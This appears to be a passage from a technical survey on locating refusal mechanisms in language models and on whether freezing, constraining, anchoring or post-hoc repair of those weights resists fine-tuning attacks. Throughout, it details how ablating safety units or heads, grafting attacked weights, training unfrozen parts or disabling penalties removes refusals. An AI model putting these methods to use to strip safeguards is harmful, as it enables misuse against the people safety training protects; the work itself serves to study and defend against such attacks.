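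Exclusive safety units made up only 1.3% of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing them from the Llama 3 model raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 29% to 93% without a system prompt and from 2% to 80% with one. In Llama 2, ASR rose from 18% to 84% without a system prompt but only from 3% to 19% with one. How much refusal depends on these units can therefore vary with the system prompt. About 70% of Llama 2's units were complex, which fits the damage Wei and colleagues did when they removed safety weights without sparing those that also support utility.

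In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of disabling a single attention head. For each harmful request, they measured how far disabling each head shifted the model's output probabilities, then disabled the head with the largest effect. This changed about 0.006% of the parameters and raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7b-v1.5, a model with weaker safety training. A second version of the method, which chooses one head for a whole dataset instead of one for each request, raised ASR to 72%.

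The effect of disabling a head depended on the method. One method shrank its query or key matrix almost to zero, so the head spread its attention evenly over all the preceding tokens and wrote an average over them into the residual stream. The other shrank its value matrix, so the head wrote almost nothing. The first method raised ASR more in both models. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from what the disabled head writes, rather than from the loss of its original output. Calling such a head "necessary" overstates the result, because the models refuse more often when the head writes almost nothing than when it writes the average.

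Which heads matter also depends on the requests. *ASGuard* (2025) reran Zhou and colleagues' search and found important heads scattered across early and late layers. The search was less effective at finding heads that matter only under a specific attack, such as rewriting a harmful request in the past tense.

The largest candidate locations for refusal are whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, compared the vectors that pairs of requests produce at each layer. In the early layers, two ordinary requests are about as similar to each other as an ordinary request is to a malicious one, but in the middle of the network these similarities begin to differ. To find the edges of this region, they scaled up the weights of a block of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as "How to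 kill the process?" If adding a layer to the block made these refusals more common, they treated the layer as part of the region.

Baek's slides on *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* list the resulting ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2b-it and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. In Llama 3, the range covers seven of 32 layers, over a fifth of the network, so "safety layers" are a much larger target than the other candidates. According to the slides, the study used few models and a private dataset of 721 items.

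The gap was missing in the available versions of these models that had only been pre-trained. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that base models distinguish harmful requests nearly as well as safety-trained ones, because a probe can pick up a small difference along one direction, while overall similarity changes only when the difference is large. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) supports this reading. Its classifiers could detect malicious requests in the early layers. Safety-trained models then turned this signal into positive or negative words in the middle layers, roughly layers 16 to 24, but models without safety training didn't.

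Later work also places refusal in the middle layers, but the exact layers differ between studies. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) scaled one layer at a time and found that refusals were most sensitive to the 13th layer in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and to the 18th in Qwen2.5. It searched only from the 11th layer onwards, so it could not have chosen most of the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues identified in Llama 3. In a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* found that adding refusals with adapters balanced safety and reasoning better on layers 17 to 32 than on layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40.

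### Newer models

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced both halves of the SNIP score. They replaced the loss on a fixed refusal with the probability that a separate judge model classifies the response as safe, and the weight's size with a standard deviation meant to estimate how far fine-tuning would move the weight. They then added random noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench.

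| Model | No noise | Random 1% | Top 1% by SNIP | Top 1% by the new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (base model) | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |

The random column shows that adding noise to just any 1% of the weights doesn't have the same effect. The last two columns are a bigger problem for a defender, because both scores are supposed to find the weights that matter most for safety, but they disagree enough to produce very different results. A developer who protected the top 1% by SNIP in 2024 would have left unprotected many weights that the newer score ranks higher.

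In ordinary models such as Llama 3, the highest scores were in the middle layers, especially in the value matrices of the attention modules. Wei and colleagues had found safety easier to separate from utility in the MLPs. The findings are compatible because the new score doesn't subtract utility, so a matrix can score high for refusal even if it also matters for everything else.

Qwen3-30B-A3B instead uses a mixture of experts. Each layer has 128 small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Many recent open-weight models use this design, and the experts look like natural units to protect. Qi and colleagues found that the highest safety scores in this type of model shift to experts in the late layers.

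*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that produce refusals by comparing harmful requests with jailbroken versions, which use rephrasing or other tricks to avoid a refusal. Experts that are consistently active for the plain version but not the jailbroken one are candidates. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this method identified 12 of 6,144 experts. Switching them off lowered the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. In three older models, switching off between two and five experts lowered each model's refusal rate by about 20 percentage points.

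That is a large effect for disabling 0.2% of the experts, but the model still refused roughly three quarters of the requests it had refused before. When an expert is off, the router sends its tokens to other experts, which evidently produce refusals too.

Studies from 2026 also find refusal more spread out than the 12 experts suggest. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suppressed refusals in three models by steering activations. Steering individual experts had on average only 54% of the effect of steering the full layer at the same location, and the gap grew when the system prompt mentioned safety. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RASET*, found that the router's choices depend mainly on a request's topic and much less on whether the model refuses, so refusal seems to happen inside the experts that would handle the topic anyway.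 *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) retrained selected experts to repair safety and got the best balance with about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer. A developer who wanted to lock the safety experts would therefore find estimates of their share ranging from 0.2% to 15%.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Suppose a developer chose to protect one of these parts anyway. Let R(P, E) be the share of harmful requests a model refuses when its protected part has weights P and its editable part has weights E, and let P₀ and E₀ be the released weights. A removal experiment finds that R(0, E₀) is low, which shows that the part is *necessary* for refusal in the unmodified model. But the developer needs the part to be *sufficient*, meaning that R(P₀, E) stays high for every E an attacker can produce. The experiment doesn't test this, because it keeps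 E fixed at E₀.

In the toy network used earlier to explain refusal ablation, removing either the attention module or the middle MLP stops the refusal, so both are necessary. But if a developer locks only these two modules, an attacker can still stop the refusal by editing the late MLP, which a removal experiment would not identify as necessary.

That late MLP originally wrote −2 along the refusal direction, so removing it raises the total from 5 to 7, and a removal experiment would have ranked it as the least important part for safety. A search for weights that support refusal is not designed to find weights that could be turned against it. Wei and colleagues found that some low-scoring weights seem to work against refusal, which suggests that real models have such weights too.

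The labels can change once training starts. Li and Kim fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on an ordinary instruction dataset and sorted its units again. More than half of the exclusive safety units and about half of the redundant units had become complex units. A map of which units matter describes the model before the attack, and it may no longer be accurate once the attacker has trained the model. Li and Kim word their conclusion carefully, saying that safety alignment is "relying on (not constructed by)" its safety-critical units.

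Results showing that removing part of a model removes its refusals are more directly useful to an attacker, who can delete that part if it is editable. They are also a reason not to rely on withholding it. A developer who released Llama-2-chat without the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues isolated would be publishing their edited model, which answers almost every harmful request and keeps much of its general ability. A sealed device has the same problem if its owner can run the rest of the model without the sealed component. Withholding makes more sense for weights that the model cannot work without, but it then protects against copying rather than against the removal of refusals.

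The remaining option is to freeze or harden that part while everything else stays editable. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) takes its title from this question. Experiments that freeze such parts have given mixed results. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning still removed refusals in most of their tests, while both Li, Yao and colleagues and Li and Kim report that freezing preserved much of their models' safety.

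## Freezing the weights that matter for safety

Wei et al. and Li and Kim reached opposite conclusions about freezing, even though they tested it on the same model and with some of the same training data.

### Freezing up to two thirds of a model

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. In each run they froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the others. They then counted how many of 100 harmful AdvBench requests the model answered.

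| Weights frozen | ASR after 10 examples | ASR after 50 examples | ASR after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

After fine-tuning on 10 examples, the attack success rate (ASR) falls steadily as the frozen share of the model grows. After 50 or 100 examples, freezing makes no real difference until it covers two thirds of the model, and even then it lowers ASR by only five or six percentage points.

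The 10% freeze should include nearly all of the 3% of weights whose removal stopped the model refusing, because both sets come from the top of the same ranking. Yet freezing those weights did nothing to preserve refusals. The failure of the 67% freeze is less surprising, because it still leaves more than two billion weights to train, and a typical LoRA attack trains far fewer parameters.

### A second set of weights

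Wei and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning had opened an *alternative pathway*, a route through the unfrozen weights to the behaviour that the freeze was meant to prevent. They took the idea from a 2024 study by a different Lee and colleagues, in which safety training left GPT-2's ability to write toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass the parts responsible.

Another possible explanation for the results in the table is that the safety scores missed some of the weights that matter. Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, tested the idea more directly. They ran a fine-tuning attack, identified the weights it used, froze those weights and ran the attack again.

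The attack was deliberately harmful. Poppi and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, in a single pass at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.) Training in one language removed refusals in all the others they tested. To find the weights responsible, they gave each weight w a score:

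score(w) = average of |(w after the attack − w before) × ∂L/∂w|

L is the loss on harmful answers, so the score estimates how much the attack's change to that weight helped the model produce them. A weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.51 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.001. A weight that didn't move scores zero, however large its gradient. Wei and colleagues used the SNIP score, which instead estimates the effect of setting the weight to zero, something no fine-tuning attack does.

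Poppi and colleagues then checked the scores by grafting. They took the original, safe model and replaced only the highest-scoring weights with their values from the attacked model:

grafted weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × attacked weights

Here m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. Grafting the top 20% made the model produce harmful content about as often as the fully attacked model. Grafting weights chosen for their importance to ordinary instructions left the model safe, so the effect depends on which attacked weights are grafted. The graft also worked on a version of Llama 3.1 that other developers had since adapted to Turkish. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.9% to 25.7% in English and from 2.9% to 19.4% in Turkish.

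To test freezing, Poppi and colleagues froze the weights that scored highly in every language they checked and repeated the attack. They then scored the weights again and grafted the newly selected weights into the original model. The violation rate is the share of test requests whose answers two separate judge models both classify as harmful.

| Qwen-2 model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
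|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Fully attacked, nothing frozen | 50.8% | 50.2% | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| Graft from the first attack | 31.7% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Graft from the attack with freezing | 30.5% | 23.2% | 16.2% | 30.8% | 17.5% |

The scoring formula guarantees that the two grafts have no weights in common, because a frozen weight doesn't move, so it scores zero and can't appear in the second selection. The lack of overlap therefore isn't evidence for alternative pathways, though Poppi and colleagues present it as part of theirs. The evidence for such pathways is in the last row, where a set of weights that excludes every frozen one still makes the model harmful, and in three of the five languages does so about as well as the first set.

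These figures are for grafts, and the paper doesn't report how often the whole model gave harmful answers after the attack with freezing, so it's unclear whether freezing weakened the attack overall. There is some evidence that it did, since the paper's overlap figures imply that the first English graft contained about 9% of Qwen-2's weights and the second about 20%. The second route seems to exist, but it seems to need roughly twice as many weights for the same effect.

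### Results in favour of freezing

Li and Kim froze whole neurons and channels rather than scattered weights. Their main version froze all the exclusive safety units and the most important 6% of the complex units, which serve both safety and general ability. Together these make up about 7.5% of the model. They trained on all 52,000 examples in Alpaca and on Dolly, a similar dataset from Databricks.

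A model with frozen parts might keep its refusals only because it has learned less overall. To rule this out, Li and Kim trained the frozen models for twice as many passes, until their training loss was at least as low as that of the unfrozen models.

In Llama 2, freezing prevented about half or more of the damage. After the model was trained on Dolly, its attack success rate on AdvBench was 11.9% with nothing frozen and 3.7% with the freeze. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, GPT-4 gave the worst possible rating to 18.8% of the unfrozen model's answers and 10.6% of the frozen model's. Freezing all the complex units as well, which covers about 72% of the model, lowered that share only to 9%.

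Llama 3 did worse. Ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly raised its attack success rate on AdvBench from 1.5% to 61.2% with nothing frozen. The rate still rose to 51.4% with the main freeze, which locked the supposed safety units, and to 40.6% with all the complex units frozen.

Li and Kim also tested LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning, which freeze all the original weights and train only added parameters. When the models were trained on Dolly, GPT-4 gave its worst rating to between 26% and 28% of their answers, compared with 18.8% after full fine-tuning. The damage was therefore greater with all the original weights frozen than with none frozen.

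The other positive result comes from freezing whole layers. Li, Yao and colleagues froze the layers they call "safety layers" during fine-tuning and reported that this largely preserved refusals. In Llama-2-7b-chat, these make up 28% of all layers.

In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the layer freeze as a baseline for their own method. They trained Llama 2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a harmless task, and measured the harmful score, the share of answers to harmful requests that a moderation model flags as unsafe. The score was 59.9% with nothing frozen and 32.5% with the safety layers frozen. Researchers have an incentive to tune their own method more carefully than a rival's, so the freeze's original authors might have got a lower score with it.

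Freezing the safety layers also interfered with learning. When Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on school maths problems, its accuracy was 70.8% with nothing frozen and 38.3% with the safety layers frozen. The frozen model may therefore have stayed safer partly because it learned less. Li and Kim guarded against this by training for longer, but Peng and colleagues don't appear to have done so.

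### Why the results disagree

Wei and colleagues disagree with Li and Kim, though both groups used Alpaca. The idea that freezing survives ordinary fine-tuning but fails against deliberately harmful fine-tuning therefore can't explain their disagreement.

Li and Kim credit their better result to choosing whole neurons instead of single weights, and to searching across the entire model instead of one layer at a time. They point out that the earlier freeze failed after 50 Alpaca examples, while theirs held after all 52,000. But those 52,000 examples did very little harm even with nothing frozen. In Li and Kim's experiment, unfrozen Llama 2 answered 5.3% of AdvBench requests after training on all of Alpaca. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, it answered 94% after 100 examples. Both papers counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as an answer, so the gap isn't explained by how they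 counted answers.

Overfitting, in which a model fits a few examples so closely that it loses other behaviour, may explain why 100 examples do more damage than 52,000 from the same source. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that overfitting on a narrow set of benign examples can make a model forget its safety training. Learning rates may also differ. Li and Kim don't state one for their frozen runs, and Wei and colleagues refer to an earlier paper's set-up. Nobody can tell whether the choice of units made any difference until someone applies both freezes to the same attack.

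Attack strength explains more of the pattern. The table below lists a weaker and a stronger attack from each of the three papers. Its last column gives the share of harmful answers that freezing prevented.

| Model and training data | Frozen part | Harmful answers, nothing frozen | Harmful answers, with freezing | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 10 Alpaca examples | 67% of weights | 53% | 23% | 57% |
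| Llama 2, 100 Alpaca examples | 67% of weights | 94% | 89% | 5% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | About 7.5% of units | 11.9% | 3.7% | 69% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | About 7.5% of units | 61.2% | 51.4% | 16% |
| Llama 2, film reviews | Safety layers | 59.9% | 32.5% | 46% |
| Llama 2, half film reviews and half harmful examples | Safety layers | 82.0% | 64.9% | 21% |

The papers define a harmful answer differently, so results can be compared only within a pair. The second pair also compares two different models, and Li and Kim froze the first 12 layers of Llama 3 because they had limited computing power. In every pair, freezing prevented a smaller share of the harm when the attack was more effective without freezing. Attackers can strengthen an attack by adding harmful data. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, freezing prevented more than 40% of the harm when harmful examples made up at most a tenth of the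 data, but only 23% when they made up a fifth. Adding more ordinary examples had a similar effect in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

Lee and colleagues' attack on Llama 3.1, described earlier, is an extreme case of this pattern. It removed essentially all refusals even though the frozen layers included all the layers that Li, Yao and colleagues had identified as safety layers in the closely related Llama 3. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) also reviews two lines of earlier work that found freezing safety parameters insufficient.

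Freezing therefore looks useful for a provider who wants fewer accidents from customers who mean no harm. It also raises the number of examples or updates that a customer needs to remove refusals deliberately, but the experiments so far suggest the increase is small.

### Limiting how the weights move

A provider can also let every weight change but limit how they change. The simplest limit keeps the fine-tuned weights close to the originals. Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Anchor* by training a model on harmful examples with a strict penalty on distance from the original weights. Between training steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. Harmless task training normally moves the weights by more than 2, so the penalty kept them unusually close to the originals and still did not prevent the attack.

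Limiting how far the model's internal vectors could drift from their original values gave a similar result. The harmful score rose from 12% to 59% with almost no further drift.

Another approach is to rule out particular directions of change. The provider can do this by *reparameterising* a weight matrix, which means writing it as a fixed part plus a function of some new trainable numbers:

W = W₀ + VΠ

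W₀ is the original matrix, V is trainable, and Π is a fixed matrix that removes every forbidden direction. The change to W therefore never includes a forbidden direction, whatever values V takes.

The provider has to choose well which directions to block. Lu and colleagues attacked a model using one rank-1 LoRA adapter per matrix. They froze each adapter's reading vector at a random value, so the adapter could respond only to its input's component along that direction. The attack still succeeded in every trial. If an attack can work through an arbitrary direction, blocking a few known harmful ones can't achieve much.

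Peng and colleagues choose Π by looking at harmful requests that the original model refuses. They record the inputs that these requests send to the output matrix of an MLP and collect them as the columns of a matrix X. They then look for changes ΔW that satisfy

ΔW X = 0

so that the matrix gives the same output as before on those inputs. In practice they calculate the directions in which the inputs hardly vary, and Π keeps only the part of each update that reads from those directions.

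For example, suppose the matrix has one row and two columns, and harmful requests always produce inputs of the form (x, 0). Π then deletes the first number in any update. If training proposes to add (3, 4) to the row, the provider adds (0, 4). For the harmful input (5, 0), the output changes by 0 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 0, whereas the unrestricted update would have changed it by 15. For the ordinary input (1, 2), the output changes by 8, so the model can still learn its new task.

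The protection fails if an earlier layer changes and the same harmful request now arrives as (5, 1). The output then changes by 4. Peng and colleagues express the general problem as an approximation, which here leaves out a scaling factor:

change in output ≈ W₀Δh + ΔWh₀

where h₀ is the original input to the layer and Δh is the change in that input. Freezing the layer removes the second term and leaves the first. Controlling the inputs alone leaves the second.

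Their method therefore adds a penalty on changes in the model's activations. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations into separate features, mostly on harmful requests that the original model refuses. During fine-tuning, the provider feeds in harmful requests and penalises any shift in the features associated with refusing them.

With both restrictions, Llama 2's average harmful score after three harmless tasks was 10.8%, compared with 52.5% without protection, and its accuracy on the tasks was unchanged. When half the training data was harmful, the score was 30.8%, compared with 82.0%. Freezing the safety layers gave much worse results.

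They also depend heavily on the learning rate. In a separate test with five passes through the data, the harmful score under the full method rose from 35% to 68% as the learning rate increased to 10⁻⁴. A provider relying on this method would also have to limit the learning rate, although fine-tuning services often let customers adjust it.

An attacker who controls training can omit both Π and the penalty, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning, so the relevant figure is 82.0%.

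### Anchoring the last layer

Lu and colleagues argue that restrictions inside the network fail because later layers can always rebuild what an earlier restriction suppressed. They propose restricting the one place with no trainable layer after it.

A transformer chooses its next token by comparing the final vector h with a fixed vector wₜ for every token t in its vocabulary:

score(t) = h · wₜ

To start an answer with "Sure" instead of "I cannot", the model has to produce a vector h that gives "Sure" the higher score. Every route through the earlier layers that leads to "Sure" has to end in such a vector.

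Before fine-tuning, the provider runs a few harmful requests, called anchors, through the original model and stores the final vector for each. During fine-tuning it minimises

total loss = loss on the customer's data + λ × average squared distance between the current and stored vectors

where λ sets the strength of the restriction. The anchors come from the provider, so it doesn't have to know which of the customer's examples are harmful.

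The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a LoRA adapter and up to 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful. Across four tasks, eight anchors reduced the average harmful score from 70.7% without protection to 5.7%, with no change in average task performance. On one task, a single anchor reduced the score from 67.8% to about 6%. Lu and colleagues explain this by showing that different harmful requests produce similar final vectors, so holding one vector in place also holds those near it. The vectors for other harmful requests were on average 2.5 units from the anchor, compared with 6.8 units for harmless requests.

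They then moved the restriction to other layers, one at a time. This almost directly tests what a provider gains by holding one layer's output fixed while everything else stays editable.

| Layer with the restriction | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.8% |
| Layer 2 | 76.8% |
| Layer 30 | 55.9% |
| Layer 32 (the last) | 5.8% |

The attack still worked on more than half the requests when only two layers came after the restriction. The experiment restricts outputs on a few anchors rather than on all harmful requests, so it doesn't prove that an intermediate layer could never work as a barrier. But the same anchors were enough at the last layer.

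A related defence, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), changes the training loss to protect the model's choice of its first few output tokens. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the average harmful score with this defence was 25.1%.

Anchoring controls what the model does at the end of a harmful request. Lu and colleagues say it doesn't directly address jailbreaks that don't change the weights. Prefilling is probably a weak point, because an attacker who writes the first words of the answer skips the choice that the anchor protects.

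If the attacker controls training, they can set λ to zero. When Lu and colleagues tested this setting, the harmful score was 67.8%. An attacker with the file could also edit the vectors wₜ, which the defence assumes are fixed. Even a provider that runs the hardware might lose control of λ. Customers of Tinker, the service described earlier, write their own loss function, so the provider would have to add its penalty to theirs.

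### Repairing the model afterwards

Some providers may prefer to let the customer fine-tune without restrictions and restore refusals afterward. *SLDR* does this by training a small adapter on two layers with 100 harmful requests and safe responses. The provider picks the layer that most increases refusal when scaled up and the layer that most reduces it.

The adapter could interfere with the customer's task, so the provider switches it on only for requests that look malicious. For each new request, a router takes the vector at one of the two repaired layers and compares it with stored vectors from known harmful and harmless requests. If the new vector is closer on average to the harmful ones, the repaired model answers; otherwise, the attacked model does.

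On Llama 3.1, this repair reduced the average harmful score from 11.5% to 0.08% with almost no loss of accuracy, and the score stayed near zero even when 90% of the training data was harmful. However, the starting score was low. Lu and colleagues' unprotected model scored 67.8% after very similar training: the same film-review task, 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, 20 passes and the same learning rate. The two papers used different batch sizes and different moderation models to judge the answers, so it is unwise to compare their harmful scores. A test on Mistral 7B is more convincing because the attack was stronger and the repair still lowered the score from 49.4% to 0.1%.

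Safety depends entirely on the router, because the attacked weights are still in place behind it. If the router misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the request goes to a model that the customer has trained to comply.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) takes a similar approach without retraining. It extracts a simple component that captures part of what safety training added to a model, then reattaches it after fine-tuning has made the model less safe. In one test, fine-tuning had raised the harmful response rate from 0% to 96%. *NLSR* (2024) repairs individual neurons instead. It finds that the best number of layers to repair depends on how the developer originally trained the model for safety, so a provider can't use one fixed list of neurons for every model.

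An attacker who controls training has no reason to run any of these repairs. They can stop after the first stage and use the attacked model without an adapter, router or reattached component.

The two approaches also differ if a service lets customers download their fine-tuned weights. A model trained with an anchor or a projection still refuses after the download, and the customer has to fine-tune it again without restrictions to remove the refusals. If the model relies on a router, the customer only has to run it without the router and the adapter.

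## When the editable weights can make up for the protected ones

In most of the freezing experiments, attackers got around the frozen weights by training the others. This isn't always possible, and a network of two matrices is small enough to show exactly when it works.

### Two matrices

Suppose a network computes

y = W₂W₁x

The developer protects W₁, and the attacker can set W₂ to anything. The attacker wants the network to compute some other map, y = Tx, so they need a W₂ for which W₂W₁ = T.

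The attacker can reach T if and only if T maps to zero every input that W₁ maps to zero. This condition is necessary because W₂ maps zero to zero. It is also sufficient. If two inputs have the same output under W₁, then W₁ maps their difference to zero. T does too, so the two inputs also have the same output under T. The attacker can therefore define W₂ as the map that takes W₁x to Tx.

Let T swap two numbers, so that (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). If W₁ = diag(2, 1), it doubles the first number and leaves the second alone. The attacker chooses

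W₂ = [[0, 1], [0.5, 0]]

The input (3, 5) becomes (6, 5) after W₁ and (5, 3) after W₂. The protected matrix changed the numbers without losing any information about the input, so the attacker could undo the change.

Now let W₁ = diag(1, 0), which replaces the second number with 0. Both (3, 5) and (3, 9) become (3, 0). Swapping the numbers should give (5, 3) in the first case and (9, 3) in the second, but no W₂ can produce both from the same vector. The closest the attacker can get is (0, 3), which has one of the two numbers right.

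An editable matrix W₀ in front of W₁ helps the attacker a little. W₀ can swap the numbers before they reach W₁, so that the 5 gets through instead of the 3, or add them, so that the 8 does. But only one number gets through either way. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions it passes on, and a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. The swap has rank 2 and diag(1, 0) has rank 1, so the attacker still can't produce the swap. With editable matrices on both sides, the attacker can produce every T whose rank is no higher than that of W₁, regardless of which directions W₁ erases.

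### From matrices to layers

Part of this argument carries over to real layers, which aren't linear. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) considers a matrix whose earlier layers are all frozen. Each training example then reaches that matrix as a fixed vector. If these vectors are the columns of H, an edit ΔW can affect the training loss only through the product ΔWH. Two edits with the same product therefore give exactly the same predictions on the training data, however complicated the frozen layers are.

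This still leaves an attacker a lot of freedom. Suppose 100 harmful requests each reach an editable matrix as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Unless the frozen layers have merged some of the requests, the 100 vectors will normally be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A single edit to the matrix can then map each vector to whatever output the attacker chooses. Fitting 100 requests doesn't guarantee the same behaviour on new ones, but attacks on refusal evidently do generalise, since they work when researchers test them on requests not used in training.

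Edits to attention can face a tighter limit. An attention module outputs a weighted average of value vectors from earlier tokens, and its query and key matrices only set the weights in that average. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out that LoRA on the queries and keys alone therefore adds no new directions to the module's output. Adapters on the value matrix can add new directions, but the rank of the context limits how many, whatever the adapter's rank. A provider who allowed adapters only on queries and keys would restrict what each module can output, but the next layer would still receive a different average and could respond differently.

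### Ways around the protected part

In a transformer, information can also bypass a module through the residual stream, an arrangement called a skip connection. In the two-matrix network, a skip connection around W₁ gives

y = W₂(x + W₁x) = W₂(I + W₁)x

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. With W₁ = diag(1, 0), the matrix that defeated the attacker, I + W₁ is diag(2, 1), and the W₂ from the first example performs the swap. The protected matrix still deletes the second number from its own output, but the number travels around it.

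To erase anything in a network like this, the protected module has to write the exact negative of what is already in the stream, as diag(0, −1) does. A module could do that for a few directions, but the stream has thousands, and an attacker who can edit an earlier layer can move the information to a direction that the module doesn't erase. Redundancy also limits erasure, because erasing one copy of some information doesn't affect copies that other modules write later.

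Skip connections carry each token's vector up through the layers, but only attention moves information between tokens. If a developer protected every attention module, that information would have to pass through protected weights. Even so, Schulman's MLP-only adapters performed no worse for leaving attention unchanged, presumably because the original attention modules already moved the information the new tasks needed.

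### Steering a network of random weights

An attacker can reuse much of what pre-trained weights contain. A harder test is to fix most of a network at random values, which contain nothing useful, and ask what the remaining parameters can do. Several theorems cover this case, differing in which parameters stay editable and how large the network must be.

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, train only the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input. They prove that a network with one hidden layer of random weights can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, with probability as close to 1 as desired, if the layer is wide enough. The proof starts from a small trained network that approximates the function. A wide enough random layer will contain, by chance, units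 very close to each unit of the small network. The biases then switch off all the other units. This works for units such as ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative, so a large negative bias keeps their output at zero.

Williams and colleagues call the layer widths in their proof "exceedingly massive" and treat the proof as showing only that a solution exists. In practice, much smaller layers were enough for easy tasks. On most of seven image-classification tasks, training only the biases of a network with 32,000 hidden units worked nearly as well as training all of its roughly 25 million parameters.

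Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, get an exact match instead of an approximation. The attacker may rescale each unit's input and shift it, which is what normalisation layers do. To copy a ReLU network with l layers of width d, they need a random network with 2l layers in which every other layer has width d². The shifts push every ReLU into the range where it simply passes its input on, so each pair of layers reduces to

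W₂ΓW₁ = W*

where W₁ and W₂ are random and fixed, Γ is a diagonal matrix of scales and W* is the matrix to copy. For d = 100, W* has 10,000 entries and Γ has 10,000 adjustable scales, so there are as many unknowns as equations. Random weights make the equations solvable with probability 1. But the attacker is using two million frozen weights to imitate 10,000, and is adjusting as many numbers as the target contains. A version with skip connections allows a narrower network in exchange for more layers, with about the same total number of weights.

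Before this theorem, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained only the normalisation parameters of deep image networks, leaving the other weights random (*Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*). Accuracy reached 82% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On the much harder ImageNet, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions 32% of the time. Training switched off about a third of the random features, much as the biases do in Williams and colleagues' proof.

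For low-rank adapters, the main result comes from Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*. They take a fully connected frozen network at least as deep as the target and equally wide, put an adapter on every layer, and let the biases change. The adapted network can match the target exactly if

adapter rank ≥ width × (target depth ÷ frozen depth)

when the depths divide evenly. A frozen network with 32 layers of width 4,096 can thus copy a four-layer target with adapters of rank 512. Those adapters have about 134 million parameters, twice as many as the target. The weight matrices must also be non-singular, which means that none of them erases a direction. Random matrices satisfy this with probability 1, but diag(1, 0) doesn't, so the theorem excludes the kind of bottleneck that stopped the attacker in the two-matrix network.

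Their transformer result is more relevant to protected modules. Adapters with a rank of half the embedding size, placed on the attention matrices, the output layer and one MLP matrix in the last block, can turn one transformer into any other of the same size. The biases must be editable, but the remaining MLP matrices keep their original values. By this result, an attacker could still produce any transformer of that size even if the developer locked nearly all the MLP matrices. The proof omits skip connections to simplify the analysis, so it doesn't strictly apply to current language models, though skip connections usually give an attacker more routes around locked weights.

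Zeng and Lee also prove that if the first layer of a random network is fixed and the attacker can change all the later ones, the network almost never matches even a one-layer target exactly. One reason is that a ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the first layer can give the same output for inputs that the target maps to different outputs. Training the upper layers was probably enough in Lee and colleagues' attacks because the frozen lower layers were pre-trained and still produced different outputs for different requests.

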